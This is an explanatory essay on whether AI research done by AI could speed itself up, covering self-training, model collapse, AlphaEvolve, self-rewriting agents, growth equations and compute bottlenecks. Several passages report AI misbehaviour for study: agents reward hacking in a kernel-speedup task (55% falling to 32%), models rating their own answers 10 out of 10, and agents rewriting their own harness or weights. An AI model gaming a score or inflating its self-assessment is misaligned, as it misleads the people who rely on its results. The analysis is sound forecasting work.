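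These were models from 2024 and earlier that had not gone through the later stages of training, so the results are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The underlying problem is more lasting. In tests where one model judged another's answers, Song and colleagues found that a stronger judge widened the gap, while a stronger producer narrowed it because a better model's mistakes are harder to detect. If a model improves at both judging and producing answers, the gap could therefore widen or narrow.

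A developer can also train a model by treating its most common answer to each question as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that, on three of its test datasets, the answer a model gave most often was right more frequently than a typical single answer. The method works only while the model's mistakes are scattered across different answers, because training reinforces any mistake that the model usually makes.

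### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training on a model's unfiltered output. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Each generation tended to be worse than the last at predicting real text. By the ninth, the model responded to a prompt about medieval churches with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

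When models learn from text generated by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't, a model that learns only from this text will have no evidence that the word exists, and neither will its successors. Unusual facts and methods of proof can be lost in the same way.

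Developers don't normally throw away their human data, however. In experiments reported in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that performance got worse when each generation's output replaced the old data, but not when it was added to the original data and all earlier output. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that accumulating data keeps the error below a fixed limit, however many rounds follow. The limit holds even though the human share keeps shrinking. After nine rounds that each add as much data as the original set, only a tenth of the total comes from people.

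Collapse is therefore real, but it results from a careless procedure and is a weak reason to expect AI progress to stop. Adding a model's unfiltered output to human data prevents a decline but doesn't improve the model. To improve, a model needs training data that is better than its typical output, and selecting that data requires a search, a test or a judge.

### Systems that improve training code

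An AI system can also improve the software that trains or runs it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an early theoretical design, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so current systems try a change and measure the result.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that does this for programs in general. A user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator that runs and scores any version of it. Gemini, Google's family of language models, proposes changes. The evaluator scores each new version, and a database stores a varied set of good ones to change further.

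AlphaEvolve made one of the kernels used to train Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. A kernel is a small program for a calculation that a chip performs very often, in this case multiplying large tables of numbers. The kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, which recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. These gains are worth a lot of money, but each is limited by the size of the part it improves.

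A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, and that one of its circuit designs had gone into the next generation. In two days it had found better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. AlphaEvolve was by then improving several inputs to AI development at once, but its own search procedure stayed fixed. It also didn't change the weights of the Gemini models that proposed the ideas, although later Gemini models benefit from faster training and better chips.

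*AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the 2025 version of the system, also covers more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known construction in 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It often developed a program to search for solutions and gave each version a limited time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. It did better on some problems when the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program.

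People's biggest contribution is often the evaluator, which scores the model's solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides it. Gains stop where nobody can specify what counts as better, and writing a good evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

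Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, ran a simpler kind of automated experiment in 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of experiment as a loop that repeatedly edits a single piece of work and keeps every edit that improves its score on test data. The work improves, but the procedure for finding edits stays as people designed it. Because the loop keeps only immediate improvements, it can get stuck when progress requires a change that lowers the score at first.

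### Agents that rewrite themselves

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the code that gives the model tools, manages its memory and controls what it tries next. The harness is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can also rewrite it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a deliberately basic agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

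After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the original. It had gained more precise editing tools and now tried several solutions before choosing the best. The improvements also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%.

The model's weights, the benchmark and the rules for choosing from the archive never changed. A run took about two weeks, and its best agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent but fell short of the best commercial ones. Much of the gain therefore came from catching up with known engineering from a low starting point. Self-modification still mattered, since progress began well but soon tapered off when the researchers had the original agent write all the changes.

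AIDE², built by Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, is a stronger successor that works on AI research tasks. One agent rewrites the harness of another, and the system tests each new version on tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm. Every version gets the same budget, so none can score higher just by using more resources. In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection. On two of these, however, it did worse than an earlier version from round 47, so the later gains didn't carry over to all four benchmarks.

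The models stayed fixed throughout, as did the agent that proposed the rewrites, which Weco's engineers had built. The main run therefore showed that an AI agent can improve another agent, but not that the improved agent is better at making further improvements. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately by having the version from round 47 propose the rewrites. In three runs of 50 rounds, it reached an average score of 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the engineers' agent proposed them. The researchers call the result inconclusive because the runs varied a lot and more would have been too expensive.

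The two experiments suggest that improving the system that makes the improvements helps a lot when that system starts out crude, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and perhaps much less once it is as good as a well-engineered tool. They don't show whether such gains can compound, and even if they do, the effect may not last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which self-amplification can be strong but temporary within one approach to research.

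Other systems in 2026 eased some of these limits. *Hyperagents*, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), lets a system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Testing every change makes searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine's extremely inefficient, so *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) has a language model compare pairs of versions instead. This is much more efficient, but progress then depends again on how well a model can judge the versions.

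An experiment from November 2026 went further by letting a model change its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model identified why it was failing and edited the weights responsible, without the usual training process. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 percentage points. In one model family, the smaller models made no edit or damaged themselves, and only the largest improved. Self-modification may therefore become more useful as models grow. But the grades still came from outside the model, and a gain from one edit doesn't show how much a series of edits could improve it.

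### From checkable tasks to the rest

Nearly all of these successes depend on a score that a computer can calculate. No such score exists for choosing a research direction, running a company or judging whether a theory is illuminating. If practice on tasks with a score also makes a model better at tasks without one, self-improvement could lead to superintelligence as defined here. Otherwise it would produce a model that is superb at mathematics and programming but much less remarkable at other things.

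Gains on one checkable task carry over to others, though unevenly. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent from SWE-bench doubled the original agent's score on another programming benchmark, from 14.2% to 28.9%. An agent developed on that benchmark raised the SWE-bench score only from 20% to 24.5%. AIDE²'s agents made some of their largest gains on a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks used to select them. Other studies reviewed in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) found that harnesses tuned on one set of tasks transfer only partly to new ones. All these tasks were scored automatically, so the results are weaker evidence about tasks without automatic scores.

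Training on checkable problems could have some wider benefit, because it rewards habits that are useful in almost any intellectual work, such as looking for one's own errors, dropping an approach that isn't working and trying several alternatives. Many open-ended jobs also contain parts that a computer can check, such as the calculations in an economist's argument that may be hard to grade as a whole.

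A developer can also train a model on tasks that are hard to check by having another model grade the answers. The quality of the grader then limits the result. When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model they examined. In another test, the model judged pairs of answers in a knockout tournament. Each round generally added less accuracy than the one before, because the wrong answers that remained were increasingly ones the model mistook for good answers. Training with a flawed grader similarly rewards bad answers that the grader rates highly.

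Even automatic tests can mislead. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up kernels and scored them on each kernel's speed in isolation. They then measured how much of the gain survived when the kernel was part of a real training program. They classed 55% of the starting agent's 38 results as reward hacking, meaning that the score improved without a matching improvement in what it was meant to measure. The final agent's rate was 32%. The decline is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but the rate is still high for a task that seems easy to check.

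AI research lies between these extremes. AI can practise on many small training experiments, which give quick results, but a year-long research programme provides only one example to learn from. Self-improvement without new human data is therefore likely to advance the technical side of AI research first, and research judgement may lag behind.

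## When would AI research done by AI keep speeding itself up?

Whether improvements compound (step 3 of the claim) depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. At first, a company's chips can run one copy of it. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies.

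Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two copies need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write 18, so progress continues but slows down. Now suppose the requirement rises only from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If this pattern held forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line between slowing down and speeding up is a requirement that exactly doubles each time, which keeps every doubling at two months.

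### The growth equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because people who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, that percentage shrinks as efficiency rises.

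Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

(dA/dt)/A = L^λ A^(−β)

This rate stays constant only if growth in labour makes up for the growing difficulty, which means that λ times the growth rate of *L* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. During steady growth, therefore,

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of labour

This ratio is called the returns to research. If it is 2, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of the research workforce. Researchers can estimate it from past research, which people did nearly all of themselves.

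*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows what happens to the equation once AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power that runs the AI researchers, *K*, multiplied by their efficiency, *A*. Replacing *L* with *K* × *A* gives

dA/dt = K^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and the growth rate becomes K^λ A^(λ−β). With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises if λ is greater than β. It stays constant if they are equal and falls if λ is smaller. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires λ > β.

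The literature uses *r* for two different quantities. Eth and Davidson's *r* is the returns to research, λ/β, while Ord's is the exponent 1+λ−β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so the threshold is the same. Below, *r* always means Ord's exponent.

The derivation assumes that more efficient training also reduces the compute needed to run the finished model. Eth and Davidson cite figures showing that the two did improve together in image recognition, where the compute needed to run a system halved every 15 months and the compute needed to train one halved every 16. The equation also counts only the number of copies, not how intelligent they are. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the equation leaves out the computing power that experiments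 need, which could make it too optimistic.

### How fast is "accelerating"?

Under this equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. That factor is 1.15 if *r* is 0.8 and 0.87 if *r* is 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take the following amounts of time:

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
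| 2nd doubling | 6.9 months | 6.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 5th doubling | 10.4 months | 6.0 months | 3.4 months |
| 10th doubling | 20.9 months | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| All ten together | 10.1 years | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |

Ten doublings make the AI about 1,000 times as efficient. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence. If it were, the take-off would still be gradual with *r* at 1.2, because it would last nearly three years. The starting speed matters as much as the threshold. If the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take under six months with *r* at 1.2 and 20 months with *r* at 0.8. Even though progress slows down in the 20-month case, it would finish more than a year before the take-off that lasts nearly three years.

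As an illustration, Eth and Davidson suppose that efficiency first doubles in one month, because a company that had automated AI research could run far more AI researchers than it now has human ones. If λ/β is 0.7, efficiency rises about 30-fold in the first ten months and progress then slows. If it is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. These figures assume that λ is 1. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is only 0.5 and λ/β is still 3, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last instead of 63%.

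Whenever *r* is above 1, the equation reaches infinity on a definite date, which is less than four years away in the example with *r* at 1.2. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Some limit would slow growth first, as overcrowding does in an animal population. Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity. If each AI researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, efficiency would grow according to dA/dt = A log A and stay finite on every date. Reaching infinity would also require the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero.

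No one knows how much AI software can improve before it reaches a limit. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the time a person becomes a productive adult. Today's largest pretraining runs use roughly 500 times as many, so software's efficiency might have to double about nine times before it learned as efficiently as a person. This comparison leaves out what evolution contributed to the brain, and human efficiency need not be the limit. Eth and Davidson also conclude that the earlier AI research is automated, the more easy improvements will be left and the more likely it is that λ will still be greater than β.

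### What the past suggests about the returns to research

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, set out several ways to estimate λ/β and applied them to different kinds of software. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates from that work:

| Type of software | Returns to research (λ/β) |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under given limits) | 1.1 |
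| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles with true-or-false variables | 3.5 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to today's leading AI. The estimate for it uses the number of people who published on the subject to measure research effort. Its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

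Eth and Davidson think such figures are too low for AI as a whole. The figures cover more efficient training, but leave out improvements that developers make after training and abilities that earlier systems lacked. Including each of these might double the figure, so their best guess is about 1 to 4. That adjustment is justified only if the effort behind the omitted improvements has grown no faster than the effort behind more efficient training. Work on a new technique usually starts from almost nothing and grows very fast, so the adjustment may be too large.

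Estimates of the returns to research are sensitive to which researchers are counted. For chess programs, one could count only the few people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. The smaller group usually grows faster in a young field, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of returns for the same progress. According to Erdil and colleagues, economists compiling the best-known estimates for other industries wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and it was unclear whose research to count.

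A measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than the assumption that effort makes no difference (λ = 0), but often no available measure does. Research effort surely matters, but the data cover too short a period and are too noisy to show how much, so an estimate of 1.4 is weak evidence that the real figure is above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

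*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a newer analysis, from November 2026, in which the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model. They found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress took more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the equation, this means β is probably positive, which makes self-sustaining acceleration less likely but still possible, because λ could be larger than β.

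### How strong is the loop today?

All of this describes a future in which AI does the whole of AI research. To judge the loop as it is now, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model adds to research that still depends on people. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

returns to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

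Research effort here combines human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute. The last factor is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e*.

Suppose better algorithms double efficiency. If this helps as much as doubling the training compute, the next model scores about 4.5 ECI points higher. But with returns to research of 1, a company then needs twice the research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The 4.5-point improvement therefore has to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point, compounded continuously.

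Cunningham and colleagues fill in the three factors as follows.

- *Returns to research: about 1.* Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. So, roughly, have the staff and chips of leading AI companies.
- *Points gained from better algorithms: about 6.5.* This is the ECI slope for training compute given earlier.
- *Rise in research effort per point: about 9%.* When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey Anthropic's engineers reported an uplift of 4, meaning that they worked four times as fast with AI. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point.

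The product is about 0.6, below the threshold of 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the uplift of 4 is very likely too high, which would make the product even lower. But they expect the gain per point to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which were too weak to help at all. Such a rise may not show up in an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the product for those eight would have been above 1.

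A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If staff and chips keep growing at a steady rate, a constant product *p* eventually multiplies the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by 1/(1−p). At 0.56, the unrounded value of Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, the multiplier is 2.3, which turns a threefold yearly improvement into a twelvefold one. Progress would slow again if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

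In a note published by METR (2026) in July, two of the nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam is far more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he refers to the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a product of 0.1 to 0.2, whereas a product of 0.6 would have to rise less than twofold.

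One model can give such different answers partly because engineers' speed is not the same as research effort. The 9% figure comes from assuming that when engineers work four times as fast, the whole research process becomes four times as productive. But an experiment that takes a week on a thousand chips still takes a week, however quickly someone writes its code. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold uplift raises the total by only the cube root of four, or 1.6. The gain is then 2.9% per point and the product 0.19, so the loop would need to be about five times stronger. With an uplift of 2, the highest figure in METR's survey of technical workers, it would need to be about eleven times stronger.

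Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a method that doesn't use surveys, which is to ask how many extra copies of a model one ECI point is worth. Older data imply 15% to 30% more copies. The contribution to research effort is this figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. No company publishes that share. The product would be between 0.1 and 0.2, which is Naam's range, if the share were 10%, and between 0.5 and 1 if it were 50%.

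Naam may weigh the inputs differently, but his conclusion doesn't require a different theory of AI progress. The stricter reading describes the recent past more convincingly, because the fourfold uplift is probably exaggerated and covers only part of the work. It is less reliable as a guide to the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

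Dwarkesh Patel expects the link between capability and research to strengthen abruptly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that automated research would then fit a great deal of progress into a single year. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. Like mathematics, AI research has many results that a computer can check, so practice could bring a similar jump. If he is right, an average from 2025 and early 2026 is a poor guide to what comes next. The comparison is stronger for writing and optimising code than for research judgement.

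### Narrow gains and temporary spurts

Even a product above 1 would not guarantee superintelligence, because the condition covers only capabilities useful for improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might solve old mathematical puzzles and discover new materials while messier fields barely changed.

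Broad abilities will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them at about the present rate. Even a system built only to optimise benchmarks could make this happen if it discovered the data-efficient learning method that Davidson expects.

An acceleration could also be short-lived. Suppose two parts of a training run each account for half its cost, and AI can improve only the second. Making that part ten times cheaper cuts the total cost to 55% of the original, an 82% gain in efficiency. Making it ten times cheaper again cuts the total to 50.5%, a further gain of only 9%. Soon the part that AI can't improve accounts for almost all of the cost, and the feedback loop weakens. A low ceiling on possible improvement has the same effect. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

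There is some evidence for such spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. People need roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but largely stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars' worth of work. This suggests that current agents make the easy improvements and then get stuck, although the result for agents comes from a single run.

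A temporary spurt might still improve AI a great deal. In a model by Burtsev, who independently derived a closely related threshold, a major new architecture or scientific idea can extend the range over which improvements amplify each other. Spurts in different parts of AI research could also follow one another closely enough to look like a single long acceleration. The outcome depends on whether AI can produce the next big idea itself or has to wait for people to find it.

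### What could change the estimate?

The estimate of about 0.6 is sensitive to every input. This table shows how it changes when one input varies and the others stay as Cunningham and colleagues set them.

| Change | Product |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.56 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.18 |
| The fourfold uplift came with the last 8 ECI points, not all 16 | 1.13 |
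| The ECI rises 40% less for each increase in efficiency | 0.34 |
| The uplift is 2, not 4 | 0.28 |
| Labour counts for a third of research effort | 0.19 |

The tenfold figure comes from a 2026 estimate of progress across the whole of AI development, which Cunningham and colleagues list but don't use. On its own, it would put the loop above the threshold, but combined with the correction for labour's share it gives only 0.39. Reliable data on how much compute companies have used to train models since 2024 would considerably narrow the range of estimates for this input.

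Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year, because companies now spend much more on running AI. That would lower the measured returns to research, since the same progress would have taken more effort. But when a larger share of spending goes to AI researchers, each improvement in them also counts for more. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without companies' spending figures.

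Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ECI slope from the effect of training compute and assume that better algorithms work the same way. But one study they cite found that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest training runs and only 1.5 a year in small ones. Some discoveries apparently help only with more compute, so they would add less if the supply of chips stopped growing. Researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected bigger computers, though, and an AI limited to fixed resources might look for different ones.

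The calculation also leaves out money. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, data and staff, and these lead to better models. Adding this economic loop makes acceleration easier to reach. If the software loop contributes 0.6, the economic loop has to contribute only 0.4. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to be slower. Acceleration that relied on it would also require growing inputs, so it is a less likely route to a sudden take-off.

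Improvements can spread between companies, too. In Burtsev's model, an industry can be above the threshold even if every company in it is below it. Suppose each of two companies has a loop strength of 0.6 on its own, and each also gains 0.5 from the other's advances through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Their combined strength is 1.1, which is above the threshold. Secrecy would weaken this effect.

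Fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold because, as Burtsev points out, more chips and staff speed up progress without changing the product. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 estimate that AI caused about 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, but even that doesn't show whether the acceleration would continue with fixed inputs. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also accelerate too slowly at first for anyone to notice.

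A more direct test would measure how much research improves when only the model changes. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of this. A company could give some research teams a model that scores five ECI points higher than the one other teams use, while keeping staff and chips the same across teams. If the returns to research are 1 and the slope is 6.5, the better model would have to make the teams' total research effort, not just their coding, a little more than twice as productive for the loop to sustain itself.

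## Could computing power or the length of experiments stop the loop?

The growth equation includes AI researchers but leaves out the chips they need to test their ideas. AI research is largely experimental, and finding out whether a new training method works usually requires training a model with it. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments. The AI researchers would also need chips to run on, which would leave fewer for experiments.

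Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for the research group Forethought, calls the compute bottleneck one of the strongest objections to a take-off driven by software alone. A sceptic can grant that AI would design better experiments, but argue that once experiments are as good as they can be, harder ideas will need more of them, and progress will slow if the number of chips is fixed.

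### What research computing power pays for

AI companies already spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. About 10% of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5, and most of the rest went to experiments and other exploratory work, including synthetic data and unreleased models. The total comes from press reports of investor documents, which relied partly on projections.

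Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 23% of R&D compute spending for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. Experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

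The spending shows that companies think experiments are worth the money, but it doesn't show how well a company could manage with fewer experiments and far more researchers.

### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists describe how easily one input can stand in for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers. If a company that wants the most research for its money then uses 2% more chips per researcher, σ is 2. If it uses only 0.5% more, σ is 0.5. A standard formula turns this into an amount of research effort:

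effort = [γX^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *X* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters. When σ is 1, the formula becomes X^γ L^(1−γ).

Let both inputs start at 1 and matter equally, so γ is 0.5. Then raise labour to 100 and leave compute alone. With σ at 0.5, effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. With σ at 1, it is the square root of 100, or 10. With σ at 2, it is (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30. The differences become enormous as labour grows further:

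| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 25,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits the speed of research, however many researchers are added. One estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. The same value in AI research would limit it to between five and six times its present speed.

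Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the condition for self-sustaining acceleration also depends on the elasticity. If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's part of research effort feeds the loop, and the condition becomes (1−γ)λ > β. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since even a human team of constant size would then make ever faster progress.

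In the middle case, where compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the returns to research have to exceed 3 rather than 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* applies this correction to an estimate based on AI companies' own staff and chips, which lowers the effective returns about threefold, to below the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson make a smaller adjustment for a fixed number of chips, lowering their best guess for the returns from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

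### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the way AI companies have responded to prices. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years from 2014 to 2024. Calculation became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. If companies choose the cheapest mix of the two, then

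ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

and σ is the slope of a straight line through the data. If compute halves in price relative to wages and companies respond by using four times as much per employee, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, it is 0.5.

The line through the 27 data points had a slope of 2.58, which would make researchers a good substitute for chips. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and a given amount of computing power can run fewer of those as models grow. Whitfill and Wu's other version of the calculation therefore divides research compute by training compute to count how many full-size experiments a company could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies put a growing share of their spending into compute. In this version σ was −0.10. The model doesn't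 allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two answers imply opposite futures, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version with full-size experiments, this means assuming that the number of possible experiments never changed. Their staff figures include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

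The more optimistic result is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold. If labour and compute are equally important, that estimate implies a ceiling of about 300 times present research effort, which would still allow a great deal of acceleration.

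Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute its research teams get, then compare the teams' progress. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

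### How AI researchers could save compute

Researchers could save compute by running smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully. Eth and Davidson imagine them removing bugs before a run starts, studying every result in depth and stopping each run as soon as the answer is clear. Some research, such as improving an agent's harness, needs no large training runs.

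Better algorithms can let researchers run more experiments without more chips. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can test twice as many such models on the same chips.

All this helps only if what researchers learn from small models also holds for large ones. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, identifies this as a crux of the debate. In February 2026 Epoch AI reported that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that help more as training compute grows. Researchers who could run only small experiments might overlook such an innovation. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training compute limits how much algorithmic efficiency a model can use. Past that limit, better algorithms add nothing until the company has more chips.

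Davidson replies that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of full-size experiments the world could run fell. If researchers strictly needed these experiments, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero. It is weaker evidence about a world with a fixed supply of chips, because total computing power kept growing. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that each new scale may have offered easy discoveries that nobody could look for before.

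Davidson also doubts limits estimated from manufacturing data. The studies often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could raise labour a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its typical one.

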